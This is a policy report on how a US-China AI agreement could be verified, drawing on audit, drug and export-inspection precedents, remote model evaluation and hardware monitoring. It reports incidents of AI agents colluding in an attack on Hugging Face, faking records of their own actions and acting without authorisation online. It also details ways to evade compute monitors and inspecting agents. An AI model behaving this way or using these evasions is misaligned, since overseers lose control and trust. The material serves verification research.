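In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies, worth around $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges in 2022. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law probably prompted Beijing to negotiate. The timing is consistent with that, because China signed an inspection protocol in August 2022, before any company had to leave the American exchanges.

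The PCAOB required that its staff be able to choose the firms and audits themselves, see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on the audits. The protocol is not public, and Chinese officials described it differently. They said they would collect and hand over the documents, take part in the interviews and agree with the Americans on how to protect sensitive data. Inspectors could read some of the most sensitive papers but not copy them.

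China also required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this kept them at a distance and let China control what they saw and whom they met. China's data law restricts transfers even to Hong Kong, so documents reached the inspectors through Chinese officials. But Hong Kong sets its own immigration rules and generally lets Americans visit for 90 days without a visa, so the mission depended less on Beijing's entry controls.

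More than 30 staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong. They chose eight audits, deliberately including types that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies, and added another when one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. To test whether China would let copies leave, they asked for two batches of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, and both arrived on time. According to the PCAOB's fact sheet of December 2022, Chinese authorities redacted nothing and arranged every interview.

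The PCAOB's findings support the claim of real access, although the board had negotiated the deal and had an interest in calling it a success. Seven of the eight audits had "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies, Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week. If Chinese officials had cleaned up the files first, the inspectors would probably have found fewer problems. In 2023 a team returned to check audits of about a dozen companies, including Didi and NetEase, according to people quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. The PCAOB later fined Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million in three cases, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*.

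Some companies avoided the inspections. Two weeks before the two governments signed the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Newer companies could choose auditors outside China. Most of the roughly 70 mainland Chinese companies that listed in the United States in the first nine months of 2025 did so, a PCAOB board member said in *Financial Statement Auditors*. The board member promised close scrutiny of these audits and said inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they had inspected in China and Hong Kong.

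The arrangement was still working in late 2026, although Washington trusted it less. At the end of 2025 the PCAOB had no finding of obstruction in effect against China, according to its page on *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new leaders would check whether there was "robust access by competent auditors". Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reports a suspicion that China may be gaming the deal. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit there by a head of the agency. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met China's top securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). China had ruled out American inspections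 on the mainland four years earlier.

The PCAOB inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit. Under an AI agreement, Chinese auditors could similarly examine Chinese AI companies while American inspectors examined the auditors' files, with the roles reversed for American companies. Foreign inspectors would then see far less code than if they sat inside DeepSeek or OpenAI, and fewer of them would be needed. If all 30 PCAOB staff stayed for the full nine weeks, they spent about 34 person-weeks on each audit, including time on separate investigations. At that rate, reviewing six AI companies once a year would take about 200 person-weeks, or the work of four or five people, compared with 60 people under the earlier estimate for resident auditors.

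File inspections depend on honest evidence from the domestic auditor. Beijing has little reason to help a private company invent revenue, so a Chinese audit firm that writes down what it finds is not defying the state. An auditor who recorded a secret training run ordered by the government would be. File inspections could therefore catch a company that was cheating its own government, but would be weak evidence that the government itself was complying.

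### Drug factories, visas and the return to visits

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories abroad that make medicines for Americans. As of 2022, 58 percent of the manufacturers supplying the American market were overseas, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Many are in India and China.

China has sometimes slowed these inspections without refusing them. Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues* describes a period when the FDA had the money to post ten more drug inspectors and seven more food inspectors to its China offices, but the Chinese government had not issued their visas. The FDA could still fly people in for single visits, but it could not add the resident staff. Because China had not formally rejected anyone, the FDA had no decision to challenge. Under a 30-day visa deadline like the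 one in the INF Treaty, the same delay would have been a visible breach.

The pandemic disrupted inspections much more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA postponed almost all foreign inspections for most of 2020. The FDA missed more than 1,000 planned inspections that fiscal year and conducted 56 percent fewer inspections, domestic and foreign combined, than in the previous two years, according to FDAnews.

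FDA inspections did not return to their earlier level when borders reopened. GAO found in 2024 that the agency had carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019. The FDA partly blamed a shortage of investigators. Pharma Manufacturing reported in 2025 that the agency was still struggling to fill posts, despite a working group set up to recruit people for China and India. Closed borders had been the main constraint in 2020, but by 2023 it was staffing. An AI inspectorate could likewise obtain visas but have too few inspectors to send.

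While its inspectors could not travel, the FDA asked manufacturers to send records, assessed some factories remotely and relied on reports from foreign regulators it trusted. It still accepts those regulators' reports in place of its own visits, but it has cut back remote assessments and plans to use them mainly in targeted cases. Because the FDA was short of inspectors, it had a strong incentive to keep assessing factories remotely if this worked as well as visiting them. Its return to visits is therefore good evidence that remote assessments found less, though legal requirements and habit may also have played a part.

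Inspectors at a factory can find things its managers would not choose to show them. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of shredded quality records at an Indian plant that made cancer drugs. A manager filming the plant for a remote inspection probably would not have filmed them. The plant stopped production, which worsened a shortage of chemotherapy drugs in the United States, and in 2023 the FDA allowed imports of an unapproved version from a Chinese manufacturer. The United States can punish a factory by refusing its products, but this also hurts American patients when there are few other suppliers.

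Even on-site inspections are weaker abroad than at home. The FDA almost always arrives unannounced at American factories but generally notifies foreign ones in advance. It has also often relied on interpreters supplied by the company under inspection. By May 2024 it was running pilot programmes with unannounced foreign visits and independent interpreters. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need independent interpreters even more, because the meaning of an engineer's answer about a training run can depend on one technical word.

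### Inspecting by video

An auditor can inspect a site by video without a visa, a flight or an exit permit. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers using video inspections to check that exported AI chips are where their buyers say they are. The auditor would watch live and tell someone at the site where to point the camera. This takes fewer resources than an inspection in person, but Avellar warns that the host could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

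The auditor can make video harder to fake by making requests nobody could have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack, reading out the serial number of the third server and unplugging one of its cables. A forger would have to generate all this convincingly and without delay. Video models keep improving, so this protection will probably weaken.

Staging is the harder problem because the chips on the screen may be real. A company could show 1,000 chips at one site, truck them overnight to another and show them again. Checking serial numbers would catch this unless someone had swapped the labels, and inspecting both sites at the same time would prevent it. The viewer also sees only the room the camera is in, not the locked door behind the camera or the extra power cables running to the next building.

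Avellar suggests constantly checking how quickly chips respond to servers at known locations, and following up any anomaly with a video tour or a visit. She considers visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, so she would keep them for high-risk exports. This approach suits ordinary smuggling, where making cheating harder helps even if some smugglers succeed. Under an AI agreement, the cheater might be a government with the world's best video models, so a video tour that shows no problems should be treated as weak evidence about a site that nobody has ever visited.

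### Export officers and the 60-day deadline

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also sends officers to visit foreign buyers of sensitive American goods. In these end-use checks, an officer looks for the goods and asks what they are for. In China, the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit. Officers must make checks there within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries they can often make them up to five years afterwards. An AI chip works for years, so a Chinese buyer could pass a check and resell the chip once the 180 days are over.

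China's commerce ministry stopped the checks by withholding its consent. An American official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) that the Chinese government had not allowed one for more than two years before October 2022. The bureau then introduced two deadlines, which the law firm Akin Gump describes in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after the bureau requests it, the bureau can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the buyer to get American goods. After another 60 days without a check, the bureau can move the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts it off from American technology for most purposes.

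Companies reacted faster than the Chinese government did. Che reported in the South China Morning Post in 2022 that Chinese companies on the Unverified List were asking American officials for checks. By December the bureau's head said that "better behavior" had followed, according to Export Compliance Daily. Officers completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year of the policy.

The same rule failed in Russia, and the bureau eventually moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already cut off most of Russia's access to its technology after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian companies had little left to lose by refusing a check. Chinese companies had more to lose, because China still bought a great deal from the United States in 2022.

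The bureau has few officers. Some are posted at seven embassies and consulates abroad, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, and other staff travel from the United States. In 2022 they carried out more than 1,100 checks in over 50 countries. The bureau then used extra money from Congress to hire two more officers to work abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily. In July 2026, Avellar considered the bureau's budget still too small, even if Congress granted the $450 million requested for the next fiscal year.

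An agreement limited to large data centres would need fewer visits than the bureau already makes. If officers could do 130 checks a year in China, all at AI data centres, they could visit each of 20 sites six times. But the bureau's current checks are short and made with the commerce ministry's cooperation, and a full chip count would take longer.

Officers can use end-use checks for AI chips as they can for other controlled goods, but the figures officials have given do not show how often they do. The checks work only when there is a known buyer to visit. Smuggled chips have passed through false buyers and other countries, so the company that signed the paperwork may not have the chips, and the company using them may not appear in American records. Avellar proposes checking more closely who owns the buyer before a sale and letting accredited private auditors do some inspections, although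 no accreditation system exists yet.

### What an AI agreement could threaten or offer

China opened its audit files and resumed export checks after the United States had fixed a penalty and a deadline in advance. American officials did not have to decide each time whether a refusal was worth a dispute, and Chinese companies knew when they would start losing money. The penalties also gave some powerful Chinese companies a reason to want the inspections. Drug factories face a permanent threat, because a 2012 law bars the sale in the United States of any drug whose maker delays or refuses an inspection.

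Without such a penalty, Chinese companies can decline. In July 2026 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou and asked to meet leading technology companies. Several refused, as Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The commission was on a fact-finding trip and had no inspection powers. Wang (2026), in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, a commentary on a Chinese state news site, pointed out that the commission had urged tighter technology controls on China the year before. A company could expect no benefit from meeting the commission and might give it material for its next report.

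U.S. stock listings would give Washington only weak leverage over Chinese AI companies. Alibaba and Baidu trade in New York, but DeepSeek is private, and Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. A company facing inspection could also delist, as PetroChina did. An AI company whose most valuable asset is its training method might well prefer delisting to showing that method to American inspectors.

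Chips would work better as leverage. The United States already restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so it cannot threaten to withhold them, but it could sell more of them to companies that accept inspectors. The Commerce Department could also make access for inspectors a condition of the licences it now requires under the November 2026 rule on remote access. Inspectors would not need a Chinese visa to visit a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and its owner would have a commercial reason to let them in. These offers would lose value as China makes better chips, and they would not influence a secret military project that runs on Chinese chips and needs nothing from American suppliers.

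A deadline for AI would have to be much shorter than the Commerce Department's. If a host stalled for both 60-day periods, 1,000 H100s running at full speed could reach ten times the training cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. The penalty would still apply, but by then the company would have the model, which might be worth more to it than American chips.

China would need its own way to get inspectors into American AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten their sales there. It could restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, as it did in 2025. That would hurt American carmakers and defence suppliers, but would only indirectly hurt an AI company that had refused inspection. Washington would have to compel the company to admit inspectors, and would be more likely to do so to keep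 its own inspectors in China than in response to a fine or a delisting.

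## Evaluating AI models from abroad

Some checks on an AI company don't require a visit. For example, an evaluator in another country can ask a model over the internet to write attack code and see whether it does. Outside evaluators currently access models in four ways.

| Access | What evaluators can learn | What stays hidden | Who travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's public interface | How the released model answers, usually with its safeguards on | Weights, training data, unreleased models | Nobody |
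| Downloaded weights | What the released model can do, even after further training | Training data, unreleased models, the company's own use of AI | Nobody |
| A contract | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off, and internal documents | Whatever the developer withholds | Often nobody |
| A desk in the developer's offices | Internal records and tools, and conversations with staff | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope | The evaluator |

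### Chinese models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese companies publish the weights of leading models, so anyone with enough computers can run them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, can therefore test these models without asking their makers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. An article on the law and policy site Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

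These tests are the clearest cases of evaluation across the US-China border. Nobody had to travel for them, so they cannot show whether a visa refusal or an exit rule would have stopped an evaluator.

Inspectors can test a model from abroad if a company publishes its weights, but they can test only the released model this way. The weights do not include the training data or a record of how much computing the company used, and the company could keep a stronger model for itself. If a rule requires testing before release, testing downloaded weights also comes too late, because the company cannot recall files that other people have copied.

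Evaluators had a harder time with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together and reported on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that the way it was hosted had limited them to selected cybersecurity tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on 41 tasks from one benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

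Downloading model weights also helps the United States more than China. The best American models are closed and not available in China, so a Chinese institute would need an agreement to get even the access that an ordinary American customer has. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights.

Beijing has reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese official would be unlikely to accept them as the findings of an impartial inspector.

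The two governments could agree on test methods and let each side test its own models. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests sharing ways to test whether models can discover new pathogens or evade human control. He warns that knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that tests for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons may contain secrets. They think joint research on verification methods would be safer. Shared methods would let both sides measure the same thing, but each would still have to trust the scores the other reported.

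### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator who questions a model over the internet sees only its answers. The developer could recognise the evaluator's account and send the questions to a weaker or better-behaved model under the same name. The evaluator could open ordinary accounts under other names and compare the answers, which might expose a company that kept a special version for testers. This comparison is impossible for a model with no public users. Without proof of which model the chips are running, the evaluator has to trust the developer's claim about which model is answering.

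*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists two further problems: keeping the test secure for both sides and making sure it measures something useful. The developer needs to protect its weights from theft, while the evaluator needs to stop the developer from keeping the questions and training the next model to pass them, which is possible whenever the questions go through the developer's servers.

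Even with better access, inspectors would still have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra's judgment draws on unusually good access, gained by taking part in the investigation at OpenAI described below. An agreement could more easily rely on tests of narrower abilities, such as breaking into a simulated network.

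### Access by contract

Developers show more to evaluators with whom they have signed agreements. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write for themselves while working on a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. An evaluator limited to public models could not have examined this risk, because it concerned what the companies do internally.

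The arrangement depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and each could redact information that concerned it. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions, partly to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator with rights under an agreement would not need to be so careful about offending companies, although its government might have diplomatic reasons to soften a finding.

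Some AI developers already give evaluators in allied countries access to their models by contract. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which Anthropic does not allow its customers to do. On 4 August 2026 the institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic had also found incidents in tests run by a contractor. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and announced on 31 August that it was lifting the pause, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The pause was clearly for safety, but a company could use similar reasons as a pretext for blocking inspections, much as Russia used flights and visas. An agreement would have to limit how long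 a developer may suspend access.

Much of this work could happen remotely. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with staff. A Chinese evaluator could do the same by video, subject to both countries' export rules.

### METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much an investigation's findings can depend on who selects the records. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, began communicating during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days in OpenAI's offices.

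METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the period the investigators could cover, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were good enough. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could say whether important material was missing. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. They also had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

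OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check whether this was enough, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board the agents had used. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the first set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, transparent search, some of which they already had. This time they matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. They learned only on this last visit that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions.

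Inspectors under an agreement could use the same check to test whether a host's records are complete without relying on the host to select the records. They would need a second set of records to compare with the first, such as power readings or network traffic. OpenAI invited this investigation and supplied both sets, but a government hiding a training run could edit both.

A fuller inquiry would examine which training runs had produced the behaviour and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's report on METR's recommendations. Anthropic has allowed longer stays. In September 2026 it signed an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate incidents involving Anthropic's models, and said its employees could share confidential information with the investigators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". Six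 METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks for one question at one company, close to the 34 that American accounting inspectors spent on each audit in Hong Kong. This kind of access can lead an evaluator to disagree with its host.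 After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers.

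Redaction protects Anthropic because METR does not build competing models. The company lets METR read its secrets and controls what METR publishes. If the evaluator came from a Chinese state institute, redacting the public report would not help, because the secret would be lost as soon as the evaluator read it. Thieves can also target a neutral evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate holding notes on every frontier company would attract much stronger attackers.

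### AI agents as inspectors

An AI agent could read a company's code and logs on site, report whether it found a violation, and then be deleted. In the automated code review that Scher favours, the AI might share only findings relevant to compliance, so no foreign expert would need to read the code. The company might then not need an export licence.

People could not read all the records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which its models had reached the open internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One case from January went unnoticed until August. At OpenAI, many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of a word). If the average was two million tokens, one person working full-time would need about 70 years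 to read them all.

METR's investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents made the investigation possible but showed poor judgment. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

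The investigators also could not rule out that their agents had lied to them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so the model was reviewing the conduct of some of its own copies. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have noticed any. This is one incident and one model, and a model trained for inspections might do better. But the company that supplied these transcripts wanted the truth found, whereas an inspector's agent might face a host trying to mislead it.

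The inspecting side would need assurance on several points before it relied on such an agent:

- The agent that both governments approved is the one that runs, and it runs every time it should.
- It sees all the relevant code and logs, which requires a completeness check like the one at OpenAI.
- The host cannot trick it, for example by hiding instructions to the agent in the comments of a program.
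- It does not side with the AI systems it is inspecting.

The host would need to know that the agent could not smuggle anything out. Even short answers can leak secrets if there are enough of them, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Negotiators would have to fix the questions or cap their number, and allow only answers from an agreed list, because a long written verdict could hide a message in its wording.

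The host would want to examine the agent for hidden functions, but if it had a copy, it could rewrite a forbidden program until the agent passed it. The inspecting side could reduce this risk by requiring the host to commit to a digital fingerprint of all its code before learning which files the agent would examine. Neither government would trust an agent that the other had built, so each might supply its own, and people would review any case where the two agents disagreed.

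People would also have to check false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 computing jobs a month, one of them forbidden, and an agent catches 90 percent of violations but wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted jobs. It would flag about 100 permitted jobs a month. If an expert needed two hours for each, checking them would take about 200 hours a month per company, and six companies would need about eight full-time experts instead of the 60 in the earlier estimate. Those eight would have to read the code themselves, so a host that wanted to weaken the reviews would need to reject far fewer people.

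## Monitoring devices at data centres

An AI agent that reads a company's logs could be misled, because a government hiding a training run could edit them. Monitoring devices on a data centre's cables would give inspectors a record that the host could not change afterwards. They would also let people in another country do much of the checking, if somebody had installed the devices properly.

### Fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves

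Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that works in four steps:

1. A device called a network tap sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of each stretch of traffic. A hash is a short number computed from data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
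2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. The operator stores the traffic itself, including customers' conversations.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them.
4. A small separate cluster reruns the declared work, for example by having the declared model answer the same questions under the same settings. If the new hash matches the recorded one, the data centre did what the operator declared.

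The operator could still train a forbidden model on its chips without sending anything out. But it would eventually want to get the model or its answers out of the building, and those would have to pass the tap. If reruns also confirm enough declared work to fill the chips' time, little capacity is left for a secret job.

The design uses no processor that both governments would have to trust. A glass splitter copies the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can recalculate each hash and notice if the tap sends anything else. The operator could also hide messages in the technical fields of network traffic, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. The two sides generate the numbers together, each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's.

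Hashes of very short messages would still reveal secrets, because the inspecting side could hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess almost any meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens. Storage is a smaller problem. In the worst case, the operator of 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

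The design's weakest point is the models' answers. Rounding can make two runs of the same model differ slightly, so a check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. This calculation assumes that the operator controls every answer and runs all the chips at full capacity. Software that gives identical results every time would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published such software for its V4 model.

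Taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world are cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the hardware for a data centre worth about $9.3 billion would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. Taps on the links between groups of chips could detect training directly, but would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the data centre. They would also miss training done within a single group. Some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 chips, so a company could complete a frontier training run inside one group without any data crossing a tap.

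### How many pieces to check

Inspectors would rerun only a small sample of the work. Suppose that 1 percent of the recorded pieces are not what the operator declared. If inspectors choose n pieces at random, the chance of catching at least one false piece is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 63 percent for 100 pieces and 95 percent for 300. Inspectors who checked 100 pieces a day would reach 99.9 percent within a week.

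These figures do not depend on the size of the data centre. But 1 percent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which would reach the training cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft in about 12 days. To detect a false share of 0.1 percent, or 100 chips at that site, with 95 percent confidence, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks. To detect 100 hidden chips at a site with a million, they would need about 30,000.

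The formula holds only if every piece of work leaves a hash, because inspectors cannot draw a piece that never passed a tap. The operator must also be unable to predict which pieces inspectors will draw. If the operator could pack hidden work into a few huge records, there would be fewer false pieces than the formula assumes, and inspectors would have to weight the draw by size. The formula also assumes that rerunning a false piece always exposes it. If reruns exposed false pieces only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of finding one, instead of 95 percent.

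A mismatch does not always mean cheating, since a faulty chip or a software bug can also produce one. A reader commenting on Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute*, a working draft on the website LessWrong, objected that a cheater could stay within the normal rate of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. The draft says that the two sides must first test the system to learn its typical errors, and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch until they can blame either a fault or a person, but it does not describe how such an investigation would work. Some investigations would surely end with an inspector looking at the machine.

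### Where the reruns happen

The cluster that reruns the work needs the operator's models and customer data, so both sides have to trust it. Baker and colleagues say that building small clusters both sides can physically secure is still an unsolved problem. Cankaya's draft would put the cluster in an audit room inside the operator's own data centre, cut off from other networks and possibly no bigger than three server racks. Each government would supply its own machines, and the results would leave only in a format agreed beforehand. The inspecting side could work from its own capital, choosing the samples and sending them in over a one-way link.

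Rerunning is easier for inference, in which a finished model answers queries, than for training. A reader of the draft pointed out that each training step depends on the ones before it, and that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software prevents an exact match. Cankaya, replying to another reader, suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Under a cap on training, inspectors could therefore check a data centre that declares only inference much sooner than one that declares a permitted training run.

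### Power and current sensors

Sensors on the power supply could reveal hidden work that network taps would miss. Chips use electricity differently when training a model than when answering queries, partly because training repeatedly pauses to update the model's weights. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

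They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. Tested on each disguise after learning from the others, the detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until an extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used similar measurements reported by software on the chip, but the operator controls that software. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an outside probe needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

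A detector trained on known forms of cheating may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor, tested on an H200 GPU, that learns only from permitted work and flags anything that differs from it. Across 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among ordinary queries, the monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

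The monitor failed when the recordings of permitted work were wrong. The first part of these reference recordings teaches the software what permitted work looks like, and the second sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle chips out of both parts, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would at least notice. When idle chips were missing from only the first part, the threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Training during the reference recording could also keep the monitor from detecting training.

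Inspectors would therefore have to watch the host make the reference on several days, because a reference from one session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. They could then run a known training job to check whether the alarm goes off, though this would not expose every kind of failure.

Kimpson used one chip and a tiny model, and did not test the monitor against an opponent who adapted to it. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, because the chip was idle for more than eight of the 8.8 hours. If one false alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. At that rate, inspectors could follow up only on patterns, such as many chips raising alarms together.

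A single power meter for the whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects large training runs by the rhythm of their power use, as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of those runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

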